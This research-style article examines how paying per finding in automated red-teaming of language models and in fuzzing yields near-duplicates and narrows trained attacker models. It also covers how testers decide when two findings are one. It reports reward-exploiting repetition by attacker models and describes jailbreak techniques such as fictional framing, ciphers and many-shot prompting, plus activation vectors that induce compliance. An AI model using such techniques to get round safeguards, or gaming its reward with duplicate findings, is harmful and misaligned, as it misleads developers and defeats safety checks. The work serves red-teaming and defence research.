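# Per-finding rewards in automated red-teaming and bug discovery, and how to handle near-duplicate finds

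## How paying for each finding produces duplicates

Automated red-teaming uses one language model to find inputs that make another give harmful or forbidden answers. In automated bug discovery, a program or an AI agent generates inputs until some of them make ordinary software fail. Developers run both hoping to find weaknesses before attackers do. The simplest way to reward the finder is to give a reward for every *finding*, meaning every input that demonstrably makes the target fail. This is called a *per-finding reward*.

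A great many inputs can usually expose the same weakness. A finder rewarded for each finding can reword an attack that worked, or change a few bytes of a file that crashed a program, and collect the reward again. Much of its output will then be *near-duplicates*, inputs that differ from earlier ones but expose a weakness already found.

### Attackers, targets and judges

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual red-teaming setup. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer is unsafe. The judge may be a purpose-built classifier or a language model that answers a yes-or-no question about the text. If the prompt asks for help laundering money, the attack succeeds if the target gives instructions and fails if it refuses.

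The judge's verdicts can also train the attacker. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, ran a simple version of this loop. In every round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, 1,536 in all. The only reward was the judge's success flag for each attack, so four successful rewordings of one trick on the same request earned as much as four unrelated successful tricks would have.

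Attack success rate, the standard measure of an attacker, also ignores whether the successful attacks differ from one another. It is the share of attacks, or of requests given several attempts, that the judge scores as successful. Tava tested the attacker on 26 further requests with eight attacks each, and reported the share of requests for which the first attack worked, the share for which at least one of the eight worked, and the share of all 208 attacks that worked. An attacker with one trick that always worked would score 100% on all three. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared its attacker with a rival on AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests. The two had comparable success rates, but CoFiBreak's attacker scored 2.1 times as high on a measure of variety.

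Measures of variety often rely on embeddings, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Researchers compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. This detects near-duplicates only crudely. With one embedding model, Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.717 between prompts that shared both the harmful request and the technique. The average fell to 0.649 when only the technique differed and to 0.347 when only the request differed. Similarity depended much more on the request than on the technique, so one technique used for two requests can look like two discoveries.

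### Fuzzers, crashes and sanitizers

In software testing, the finder is often a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of inputs to make other software fail. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word to a 1990 program that produced streams of random characters. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) describes the loop that most later fuzzers use. The fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, alters one, runs the target on it, keeps the altered input if the run showed interesting behaviour, and repeats. Because the fuzzer makes new inputs by altering old ones, many of them resemble each other.

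In fuzzing, the counterpart of a judge is a program that decides whether a run broke a given security rule. Manès and colleagues call this program a bug oracle. The oldest oracle checks only whether the target crashed, meaning it stopped abnormally. Many memory errors don't stop a program immediately, so developers often build the target with a sanitizer, a tool that checks for errors such as reading past the end of a block of memory and reports what happened and where.

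Language-model agents now do this work too. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic et al., 2026) gave three models the source code of open-source projects and, for each project, a harness (a small program that feeds an input to the code under test). The prompt encouraged the models to produce as many inputs as possible that crashed the code in distinct places. When a crash matches an earlier one from the same run in its error type and in up to three function names, the model receives the verdict "duplicate" and no credit.

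A reward for any crash would be easy to earn. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on a model trained partly on security tasks, notes that complex C and C++ projects have dozens of reachable crash paths. In that training, the agent had to reproduce a particular bug and earned the reward only if its crash matched the type and location in the sanitizer's report on that bug.

### The arithmetic of repetition

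Suppose a finder already knows one weakness. Variants of the input that exposed it succeed in 80% of attempts, while searches for a new weakness succeed in 2%. (These figures are invented, but the reasoning does not depend on them.) In 100 attempts, a finder that only produces variants earns 80 payments on average, and one that only searches earns 2. If each distinct weakness earned only one payment, the variants would earn 1 and the searches would earn 2, provided the two new finds have different causes.

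The finder loses an average of 0.78 of a payment for each attempt it moves from variants to search. For both to pay equally, a new weakness would have to earn 40 times as much as a variant (0.80 / 0.02). If payment is instead made per distinct weakness, the finder's best plan is to collect once on what it already knows and use its remaining attempts to search.

A finder that starts with no known weaknesses also earns more by submitting variants than by continuing to search. If it spends 1,000 attempts searching, it earns 20 payments on average, for up to 20 weaknesses. If it searches only until its first success, which takes 50 attempts on average, and spends the other 950 on variants of that find, it earns about 761 payments, all for the same weakness.

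A much smaller gap than 80 to 2 would have the same effect, because when every success pays the same, any advantage in success rate makes the variant the better-paid choice. Tava found that attacks worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often when their closest predecessor had succeeded than when it had failed. This comparison is looser than the one in the example, because an attack near an old failure is not necessarily a search for something new. The result also comes from a single run of each experimental setting.

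Beutel and colleagues report that attackers in earlier red-teaming work overfit to their reward and repeatedly produced nearly identical successful attacks. The repetition is not always this severe. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the successful attacks of the best trained attackers were only slightly less varied than those of the untrained model, and among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also appeared more varied. Rewarding each finding pushes an attacker toward duplicates, but how far it moves depends on the rest of its training.

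### Who bears the cost

Duplicates mislead the target's developer. A developer who receives 80 findings, makes one repair and sees all 80 disappear may believe that 80 holes have closed. A finder that reported 2 separate defects would have done more for the product but looked far worse on a chart. Before the repair, the 80 open findings can also make a product with one defect look as if it has many.

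Duplicates also make the findings less useful for training a defence. In two of Tava's three settings, the target also learned, after every second round, from at most 64 pairs of examples built on successful attacks. If most successful attacks use the same trick, most of those pairs will too, and the target gets little practice against anything else. Tava therefore treats a narrow set of attacks as a loss of the coverage that red-teaming is supposed to provide.

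This harm is plausible but not inevitable. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) tested safety monitors, which learn to recognise inputs likely to make an agent fail, after training each on a single fuzzer's output. Monitors generally did best on failures from the fuzzer that had supplied their training data, but most also did well on failures from other fuzzers, and one scored between 97.33% and 99.83% on those. This is probably because the failures from different fuzzers had much in common. Attacks on language models may have less in common, in which case narrow training data would do more harm.

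Duplicate reports take time from maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, often unpaid. Stenberg (2026), the lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that assessing one report takes hours to days. A duplicate takes up some of that time before anyone recognises it. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that look for vulnerabilities, attributes maintainers' overload to agents, which have made producing a report take much less effort than reviewing it. It also cites bounty platforms, which pay outsiders for reporting bugs, as saying that submissions have more than doubled since early 2026.

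Figures for the volume of reports do not measure how many are duplicates. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, the security inbox of the encryption library OpenSSL went from around nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70, but that total includes new and valid reports. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Duplicates may account for part of that drop, but raw findings normally include false alarms too.

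The best numbers come from Klees and colleagues, who compared a popular fuzzer, AFL, with a modified version, AFLFast. AFL classifies crashes as "unique" based on which parts of the code a run passes through. For one target program, the researchers applied every later bug fix and recorded which crashing inputs each fix stopped. Nine fixes stopped all 57,142 supposedly unique inputs, an average of more than 6,300 per fix. AFLFast had produced many more of these inputs than AFL, but it was only slightly more likely to find more bugs in a given run. Comparing the fuzzers by crash count would have suggested a much larger improvement than the evidence supported.

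Agents can produce similar distortions even after obvious duplicates are removed. On one challenge in the benchmark by Sheng and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, recorded eight distinct crashes, while Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest, recorded four. Over all 77 challenges, however, Opus 4.8 scored 196 points and Haiku 4.5 scored 58. The benchmark counts at most three crashes per challenge, so one easy target cannot dominate the total.

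### What variants are good for

Near-duplicates are useful for testing a repair. A patch may block the exact input in the report without fixing the defect, and a safety filter may learn to block a phrase but not the trick behind it. Running many variants against the repaired target is an easy way to check for this. Each of the 80 variants is then a separate test, even though together they were worth only one discovery. Some competitions have written this kind of testing into their rules.

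Repairs need more checking than they often get. In *SoK*, Bai, She and colleagues (2026) studied 6,946 repaired bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, all reported by Google's automatic testing system syzbot. At least 4.1% of the repairs corrected another repair in the same collection. They also consider a single crashing input a weak test of a proposed patch. Testing variants of that input might not catch every bad repair, though. In one case they describe, the first patch broke a different kernel rule, which applied to connections in another state, and variants of the original input might never have reached it.

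A duplicate report can still help if it explains the bug better. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) describes an agent that reported a bug in V8, Google's JavaScript engine, a day after V8's own fuzzers had found it. A V8 developer thanked the finders anyway, because the fuzzers had provided no explanation of what was going wrong.

### Honest repetition and deliberate splitting

Many duplicates arise without anyone trying to be paid twice. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) reported that Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained in May 2026 of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". Each of those people may have sent one report in good faith. A fuzzer can also produce duplicates without any intent to collect twice, by hitting the same faulty line ten thousand times.

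In deliberate splitting, a finder knows that one missing check causes eight crashes but files eight reports because they earn more than one. A per-finding reward also rewards finders who repeat themselves honestly, and it is often impossible to distinguish the two from the findings alone. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark can credit one defect several times if the model reaches it through different sequences of functions, so a model will collect that extra credit simply by following its instructions.

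Trained attackers fit neither description well. Reinforcement learning can produce the splitter's pattern of output even if the attacker doesn't know its successes share a cause. The difference between accidental and deliberate repeats still matters to whoever designs the payment. Accidental repeats only need sorting, and a rough rule for grouping them may be enough. A splitter who knows the rule can alter inputs until they land in separate groups, and training can teach an attacker model to do the same once the rule is part of its reward.

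## Why trained attackers narrow to a few attacks

After enough rounds of training, a few attacks can make up most of an attacker model's output. Song and colleagues call this diversity collapse. The reward is partly responsible because it favours attacks that succeed slightly more often than others. Chance also contributes, because training can lose an equally effective attack if the attacker happens not to write it.

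### What the reward favours

Along with the reward, developers usually apply a penalty for moving away from the starting model, mainly to keep the attacks readable. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, give the standard form. Let p0(x) be the probability that the starting model writes attack x, p(x) the probability that the trained attacker writes it, and R(x) its average reward. Training then tries to maximise

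average R(x) − b × KL(p, p0)

where b is the weight of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models have the same output probabilities and grows as they move apart. The attacker that maximises this quantity, written q, is

q(x) = p0(x) × exp(R(x)/b) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This follows from rewriting the first expression as b × log Z − b × KL(p, q). The first term does not depend on the attacker, and the second costs nothing only when p equals q.

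Let R1 and R2 be the success rates of attacks on two weaknesses. Dividing one weakness's probability by the other's cancels Z and leaves their starting ratio times exp((R1 − R2)/b). If the success rates are equal, the exponent is zero and the ratio doesn't change. If they are 0.9 and 0.6 and b is 0.05, the exponent is 6 and the ratio is multiplied by e^6, about 400. An attacker that began by targeting both equally often would end up targeting the second about once in 400 attacks, even though attacks on it still succeed 60% of the time.

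The penalty therefore preserves the starting model's mix of techniques, which may not be varied. If the starting model used one technique nine times out of ten, the optimal trained attacker would still do so even if a second technique worked equally well.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same mathematics that the best penalised model cannot collapse. The paper defines collapse as giving some option zero probability, which the best penalised model never does if the starting model gives every option some probability. But a tester who draws 100 attacks from the attacker in the example will probably not see the weaker technique.

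*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. When Hong and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, heavier penalties gave more varied attacks that worked less often, and no weight they tried gave both variety and success. Making the attacker's word choice more random also increased variety, but much less than an explicit reward for novelty did.

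The attacker would narrow less if the penalty were reversed, so that it penalizes dropping outputs the starting model would have produced. Even then, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that all strategies other than the best one together keep at most their combined starting share multiplied by b and divided by the reward gap. In the example, the weaker technique could keep up to 8% of the attacks instead of a quarter of one percent. Training an attacker to use each attack in proportion to its reward, as in *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026), would lead it to use techniques with rates of 0.9 and 0.6 in a ratio of only 1.5 to 1.

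### How equally good attacks disappear

The formula describes ideal training, which accounts for every possible attack, but actual training uses only the attacks that the attacker writes. Suppose two techniques succeed equally often, but one batch happens to contain seven successes with the first and three with the second. Training raises the probability of the first technique more, so the next batch will probably contain more attacks that use it, and it will again receive more rewards. A technique that the attacker doesn't write gets no reward, however well it would have worked. Its probability also falls when another technique's rises, because probabilities add up to 1.

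*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy problem with three correct answers that all earn the same reward. The training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs for each prompt and compares each output's reward with the group's average. Answers that started with a higher probability came up more often and received larger updates, so their lead grew. Once an answer became too rare to sample, it did not return. The model's total probability of answering correctly stayed high, so tracking the success rate would not have revealed the narrowing.

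Large batches delay this loss but do not rule it out. In a round of 1,536 attacks, the number in Tava's experiments, a technique with a probability of 1% appears about 15 times. At 0.1%, roughly one round in five contains no example of it, and at 0.01%, about six rounds in seven contain none. Once a technique stops appearing, the penalty offers little help, because Tava's training computes it on attacks that the attacker has written. It can hold back the dominant techniques, but it cannot act directly on the missing one.

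### Earlier attackers that narrowed

This problem appeared in the first work to train one language model to attack another. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) rewarded an attacker for asking a chatbot questions that drew offensive replies. They added a penalty to keep the attacker from collapsing to a single question, and tried it at three strengths. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, compared with 3.7% before training. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker kept asking what someone would do if they were invisible. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied and as difficult as those written by paid human testers.

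*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) removed a reward for varied prompts from two attackers, one looking for toxic answers and one for untruthful answers. Both collapsed onto a very narrow set of prompts. One sample from the toxicity attacker was little more than the words "would you" over and over.

Training doesn't always narrow the attacker's questions. *No Offense Taken* (2023), a smaller study similar to that of Perez and colleagues, measured how much the wording of the questions overlapped. With one starting model, training raised the share of offensive replies from 42% to 69%, and the overlap score rose from 50.96 to 59.48. With a weaker starting model, the share of offensive replies rose only from 3.7% to 4.2%, and the overlap score fell from 45.02 to 38.81. The weaker model may not have narrowed because it rarely succeeded, which left few successes for training to reinforce, but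 two training runs are too few to tell.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, reported the narrowing that Tava later set out to reproduce. Their system, AdvGRPO, trains an attacker with GRPO and can alternate this with training the target. A judge model gives the attacker graded scores, rather than a plain success flag, for how fully the target's answer met the harmful request and for the quality of the attack. After 200 training steps against GPT-4.1, an attacker built on the open model Qwen2.5-14B had a success rate of 83.9%. Almost all of the sampled attacks that the researchers read presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel.

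They then tried to restore variety by making the attacker's word choice more random. A bonus for randomness in the first five tokens (words or pieces of words) of each attack led the attacker to use documentaries, screenplays and training courses. It also lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points, and the researchers judged that every variant still used the same technique of hiding the request inside a harmless fictional or professional setting. A 50% larger bonus made the attacks incoherent. A second method, which keeps randomness roughly constant during training, did not change the success rate, and the attacker kept using the thriller. The comparison did not include the untrained attacker, so it doesn't show how much variety training had removed.

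The narrow attacks may also have weakened the target's training. Attacks from HarmBench, a standard test set, worked 18.8% of the time on the original target and 4.7% on the best trained one. For a collection of jailbreaks in a different style, the success rate fell from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the attacker's narrow range explains this proportionally smaller improvement, but they did not test this by training a target against more varied attacks.

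### Tava's three runs

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the narrowing with a simpler reward and measured it against the untrained attacker. The attacker was again Qwen2.5-14B, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small open model from Microsoft. The attacker's only reward was the judge's success flag, with a light penalty (weight 0.005) for moving away from the starting model. Each round updated the attacker twice and then the target once. Tava did three runs of 12 rounds, so each attacker received 24 updates.

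After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests from AdvBench. Tava converted the attacks into embeddings and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of attacks on the same request. Let d_b(u) be the average distance for request b after update u. *Attack Diversity Retention* (ADR) is then

ADR(u) = sum of d_b(u) over all requests / sum of d_b(0) over the same requests

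where update 0 is the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means that they have lost a quarter of their spread. Since ADR only compares attacks on the same request, the large differences in similarity that Song and colleagues found between requests do not distort it.

At the final check, ADR was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. The share of requests on which the first attack worked against the original target rose by 0.81, 0.58 and 0.77. All three runs met the standard Tava had set in advance, which required ADR and its whole 95% confidence interval to lie below 0.75 and the attacker to remain effective. None had met it at the checks after rounds 4 and 8.

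ADR reached these values unevenly. In the first run, it rose to 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In the second, it reached 1.66 after two updates, and in the third, it started at about 1 and then fell. Only about 4% of training attacks succeeded at first, so early training may have pushed the attacker away from its usual failures before it had learned any successful pattern. Tava did not test this explanation.

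Even after training, most pairs of attacks were not near-identical. Tava counted pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 as near-identical, and their share rose from between 0% and 4.5% before training to between 13% and 21% after it. An automatic classifier also sorted successful attacks into seven broad techniques. In the last round of the first run, it assigned 79% of them to hypothetical framing, which includes fiction and thought experiments. In the third run, that technique's share was only 32%, and three others had between 17% and 30% each. ADR was still 0.63 in both runs, so attacks can become more alike while several techniques remain in use.

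Two features of the design probably make the result look firmer than it is. Tava decided to end training partly because of the budget, but only after seeing that the confidence intervals in all three runs were below 0.75 at update 22. ADR could swing considerably, and in one run it went from 0.66 back up to 0.83 within two updates, so stopping after a series of low readings can exaggerate the loss. Tava also used the same small panel of 26 requests to follow the training and to judge its outcome, and never scored the 380 requests set aside for a final test. Still, the loss was widespread within the panel. Of the 25 requests with enough valid attacks to compare, 22 to 24 had less varied attacks at the end of each run. Attacks on the 96 training requests had also lost about a third of their spread since the first round.

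### Where the narrowing begins

In the follow-up study, whose reward and batch sizes are in the previous section, Tava looked for the cause by running the training once in each of three settings. In the first, the target learned alongside the attacker, as before. In the second, the target stayed frozen. In the third, the target learned, but the attacker's learning rate (the size of its training steps) was halved.

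| Setting | ADR after 12 updates | ADR after 24 updates | ADR after 24 updates, adjusted for length | Successful attacks after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target learns | 0.891 | 0.552 | 0.68 | 83.7% |
| Target frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 | 0.57 | 67.3% |
| Target learns, attacker's learning rate halved | 0.995 | 0.705 | 0.84 | 53.4% |

A learning target delayed the narrowing in this experiment but did not prevent it. ADR first fell below 0.75 after 10 updates with the frozen target and after 16 with the learning one, and by update 24 the two were close together. The earlier narrowing against the frozen target is evidence against the explanation that a learning target causes narrowing by blocking one technique after another until few remain. The length of the delay is uncertain, because the ADR values differed by 0.16 by the end of the first two updates, during which the two settings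 were identical. Each update to the target was also small, and a target that learned faster might have had a different effect.

The narrowing was easiest to see in how the attacks began. With the learning target, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of training attacks a quarter of the way through training. In the last four rounds of attacks, a single opening accounted for 83% to 88%. Late in training, attacks with the common opening succeeded only modestly more often than the others (62% versus 52%).

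The formula shows why such a small advantage can matter so much. With a penalty weight of 0.005, a gap of 0.10 in success favors the more successful opening by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. That factor describes the ideal attacker, whereas in practice GRPO rescales the rewards and training stops long before reaching that ideal. Still, a penalty this light does almost nothing to keep the less successful openings in use.

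GRPO adds to the pressure by comparing each attack with the others in its group. An attack's training signal is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 61% of attacks succeed, the standard deviation is about 0.49. Attacks that succeed 52% of the time then receive an average signal of about (0.52 − 0.61)/0.49, or −0.18, so training makes them rarer even though more than half of them work. Tava's records roughly match this. Around updates 9 to 14, attacks with the common opening received a positive signal on average. From update 17, their signal was near zero, while attacks with other openings received between −0.12 and −0.18.

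Tava also re-examined the 72 attacker updates from the first study. In every update, including the first, the successful attacks were more similar to one another than the attacks as a whole, so an attacker that learns from its successes learns from a narrower set than it wrote. Hypothetical framing made up 7% to 8% of all attacks over the first three updates but 10% to 18% of the successful ones. Over the last three updates, it made up 41% to 74% of all attacks.

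Tava ruled out biased selection of training examples as a cause of the narrowing. Between about 1,170 and 1,490 attacks per round carried a training signal, and the software randomly selected at most 512 of them for training. The selected attacks were as varied as the full set and contained the common opening at nearly the same rate.

This evidence fits the explanation that small differences in success, reinforced round after round, narrow the attacker, but it does not prove that explanation. Tava did not measure whether an update made particular attacks more likely, or change the reward to see whether the narrowing stopped. In the first study's records, a technique that did especially well in one round was hardly more likely to make up a larger share of attacks in the next. The differences in success might also come partly from the judge, if it tends to accept answers to certain kinds of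 attack.

### The optimiser and attack length

The narrowing might instead be a side effect of the optimiser, the procedure that turns rewards into changes to the model. GRPO cannot be the only cause, because Perez and colleagues saw narrowing with an older algorithm, A2C, and Hong and colleagues saw it with PPO. The attackers in Tava's first study also narrowed despite four safeguards against known faults in GRPO training, including limits on the size of each update and a correction for its bias toward long outputs. One safeguard, clipping, reduces the incentive for large changes in probability. It probably has little influence on the overall direction of training, since *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that clipping has no effect when the steps are small enough.

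Unusually large updates are a more plausible cause. In the follow-up, the attacker facing the frozen target moved very far from the starting model in each of its first two updates, and it was also the first to narrow. Those updates may have made it narrow sooner. But with the learning rate halved, the attacker made only small updates and still lost 0.295 of its ADR by the end. The smaller updates also slowed its improvement in attack success, so it may have kept some of its variety only because it had learned less.

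Attack length is a confounder. Longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training, and by the end of the first study the attacks had grown to between 1.16 and 2.07 times their original length. Comparing only attacks of similar length raised the final ADR values from 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, so length accounts for about a fifth of the apparent loss. The adjusted confidence intervals all stayed below 1 but extended above 0.75, so the loss may be less than a quarter. The adjustment is rough because nearly all the late attacks in two of the runs fell into the longest category. However, the run in which length grew least had the lowest final ADR. In the follow-up, the adjustment had the largest effect with the halved learning rate, where it removed about half of the decline.

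Tava also measured how many three-word sequences the attacks on one request had in common, and that overlap hardly changed during training. The attacks shared an opening and their embeddings became more similar, but most of their wording still differed. Tava used only one embedding model and had nobody sort the attacks by technique, so ADR alone cannot show how many distinct techniques the attackers lost. Better evidence comes from Bullwinkel and colleagues, who read attacks and repeatedly found the same fictional framing under different wording.

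## When two findings count as one

Late in training, most of the attacks Tava's attackers wrote shared an opening but little other wording. Eight such attacks could count as eight findings or as one weakness found eight times, depending on how testers decide whether two findings are the same. Testers use at least five criteria, from identical inputs to a single repair that stops both failures.

### Five criteria

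Two findings have the *same input* if the files or prompts are identical, which a program can check instantly. Counting distinct inputs is useful to someone assembling regression tests, which developers rerun after every change to see whether old failures have come back. But rewarding each distinct input does nothing to discourage near-duplicates, because changing one byte or one word makes a new input.

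Findings have the *same symptom* if the failures look alike from outside. In software, that might mean the same type of error at the same line of code. In a language model, it might mean the same dangerous information in the answer. People who deal with the consequences want to know the number of distinct symptoms. A policy team, for example, needs to know which harmful answers users can obtain. But this count reveals little about causes, since unrelated defects can cause the same failure.

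The *same path* means the program ran through the same functions or branches on its way to the failure. An engineer debugging a crash wants findings grouped this way because the path shows where to start looking. The text of an attack on a language model doesn't show such a path. The nearest equivalent is the pattern of activity inside the model.

Two attacks use the *same technique* if they rely on the same trick, whatever they ask for. Red-teamers want a count of distinct techniques when they plan what to try next, but the count depends on how finely they divide them. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) counts 28 jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse), each a template that fits any request. Nineteen use ciphers, so a coarser list would merge many of them. Some of the 28 combine several techniques and could belong under more than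 one heading. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts dialogues from a red-teaming challenge into only seven families, and the family of impersonation and fictional scenarios appears in 51% of the dialogues.

Finally, two findings can share the *same repair*. Developers usually want the number of distinct repairs most, because it shows how much work they have to do. It is also the hardest count to obtain, since someone has to make each repair or at least work out what it would be.

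### The fix test

Klees and colleagues say that what makes a bug distinct is subjective, but they give a workable test. Two inputs that crash a program expose the same bug if one suitably "minimal" fix stops both crashes. A fix usually covers more than the one input in the bug report. A length check, for example, stops every input that is too long.

Without that condition, five bugs that a developer repaired in a single change would count as one. Klees and colleagues found a similar case in their own measurements when they read every commit (a recorded change to the source code) that had stopped a crash. One commit had imported a whole batch of changes, and they split it into five separate fixes. They also used sanitizers to check that a crash had not disappeared by accident.

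The CVE Program assigns standard ID numbers to publicly disclosed vulnerabilities so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, recommend separate IDs for "different, Independently Fixable Vulnerabilities". An organisation that cannot tell whether two issues are independently fixable should assign them a single ID.

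An older version of the rules, MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules* (last updated in 2018), defines a bug as independently fixable if a developer could write a fix for that bug alone, whether or not the developer actually fixed it separately. A common sign is that the bug affects different versions of the product from the others. The CVE Program (2016) had proposed this test in a draft for comment, as a replacement for counting by vulnerability type, which is close to counting by technique.

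### Hard cases in software

Klees and colleagues give the example of a formatting function that damages a piece of text, which makes a later function crash. Two other functions call the formatting function, so two routes lead to the crash. Comparing full paths gives a count of two bugs, but the fix test gives one because correcting the formatting function stops both crashes.

A developer could instead add a check to only one of the callers. That would stop one crash and leave the other, so on a literal reading the two crashes are independently fixable and count as two. They should count as one, so a repair should qualify only if it corrects the fault itself, rather than blocking one route to it. CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure, similarly advises developers to look for other routes to a flaw before deciding what to fix, because a report often describes only one.

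It isn't always obvious which function is at fault. If the documentation of the formatting function tells callers to check the text first, both callers have made a mistake, and there are two bugs. The CVE rules make a similar distinction for products. Each product known to use a shared function or specification insecurely gets its own ID if there is a secure way to use it. Otherwise, one ID covers them all.

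If a developer adds two missing checks in one commit, the fix test counts two bugs, because the developer could have added either check alone. Without the condition about minimal repairs, the test would count one. Two errors can also count as one when the first causes the second. For example, if a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory) happens only after an integer overflow (a number growing too large for its storage), the CVE rules treat them as one vulnerability.

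**A redesign that removes a whole class of bugs.** Suppose a team rewrites a file parser in a language that checks every memory access, and forty crashes, each with a separate cause, disappear. If any repair were allowed, they would count as one bug, since the rewrite fixes them all, as would deleting the parser. The minimal-repair condition keeps the count at forty because forty smaller fixes would also have worked. The CVE rules give the same count because they assign IDs to vulnerabilities rather than to fixes. But a manager deciding whether to pay for the rewrite would want to know that it removes all forty.

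These cases also show that the fix test is partly circular. To decide whether a repair is minimal, a developer already needs some idea of what a single fault is. The CVE rules leave the interpretation of "Independently Fixable" to whoever assigns the ID and include a procedure for disputes. This is usually tolerable in software because engineers who read the same code often agree about where the fault lies.

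### One framing for fifty requests, fifty framings for one request

Engineers have no comparable code to read when the target is a language model. An attacker might use one fictional framing to obtain answers to fifty different harmful requests. This is one finding if counted by technique, but fifty if counted by symptom, which here means each harmful answer. If the attacker instead makes one request under fifty framings, the counts are reversed.

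Both counts are useful. A developer trying to stop fictional framings from working on the model needs the count by technique. Someone responsible for keeping a particular set of weapon instructions from users first needs to know whether the model gives them out at all, then how many framings still work.

The fix test does not settle which count is right, because developers can block either the framing or the topic. A filter that recognises the fictional framing could block all fifty requests that use it. Training the model to refuse one topic, however the user asks, could block all fifty framings of that request. An attack that combines the framing with the topic would fail after either fix, and neither fix is clearly smaller.

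### Repairing a language model and testing other attacks

A developer can still apply a version of the fix test by patching the model, or a filter in front of it, against one attack and checking which other attacks stop working. The closest experiments are in *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

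The researchers used six attack strategies. One hides requests in a cipher, one fills the prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers, and one steers a conversation towards a forbidden topic over several turns. The others rewrite a prompt until it works, nest the request inside another task, or persuade the model to add a warning instead of refusing. For each strategy, the researchers also prepared an altered version and withheld it from the defence until testing. For example, they might give the defence requests in a Caesar cipher and then test it on requests in Morse code.

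The researchers gave each defence a few successful attacks per strategy. They then used a language model to write variants of those attacks aimed at other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy, and adapted the defence to these as well. They produced these near-duplicates deliberately so that the repair would cover more than the original input. They tested five kinds of defence on three target models, GPT-4o and two smaller open models.

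The most effective defence fine-tuned a filter that checks each prompt before it reaches the target. Given one example of each strategy, it reduced the success rate of new attacks by an average of 99.6% for the familiar form and 93.6% for the altered versions. Another defence had a language model write regular expressions (text-matching patterns). With one example per strategy, it also cut the success rate of familiar attacks by a factor of more than 15, but its effectiveness dropped much more on the altered versions.

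An attack and its altered version could therefore count as one weakness if the developer fine-tunes a filter, and as two if they write text patterns. The number of generated variants matters too. Averaged over familiar and altered attacks, the success rate was 12% when the fine-tuned filter was trained only on the original examples and about 1.3% when it was trained with the full set of variants.

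These experiments support treating each strategy as roughly one weakness, at least for the fine-tuned filter. They provide little evidence about whether different strategies exploit the same weakness, because each defence had been given examples of all the strategies it faced. Testing that would require making a separate repair for each strategy, then attacking each repaired system with the other five.

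### Whether jailbreaks share an internal mechanism

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked inside the target model instead. They studied 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each effective type, they recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) for requests with and without the jailbreak, then averaged the differences to get a "jailbreak vector" for that type.

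They then subtracted one type's vector from the model's activations while it answered jailbreak prompts of various types. All of these prompts had previously worked, so the starting success rate was 100%. Depending on the vector and the model, the average success rate fell to between 0% and 14%. Even the vector from a method that appends unreadable strings of characters stopped jailbreaks written in ordinary language. Adding a vector to the activations while the model answered a plain harmful request made it comply in 27% to 93% of cases, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

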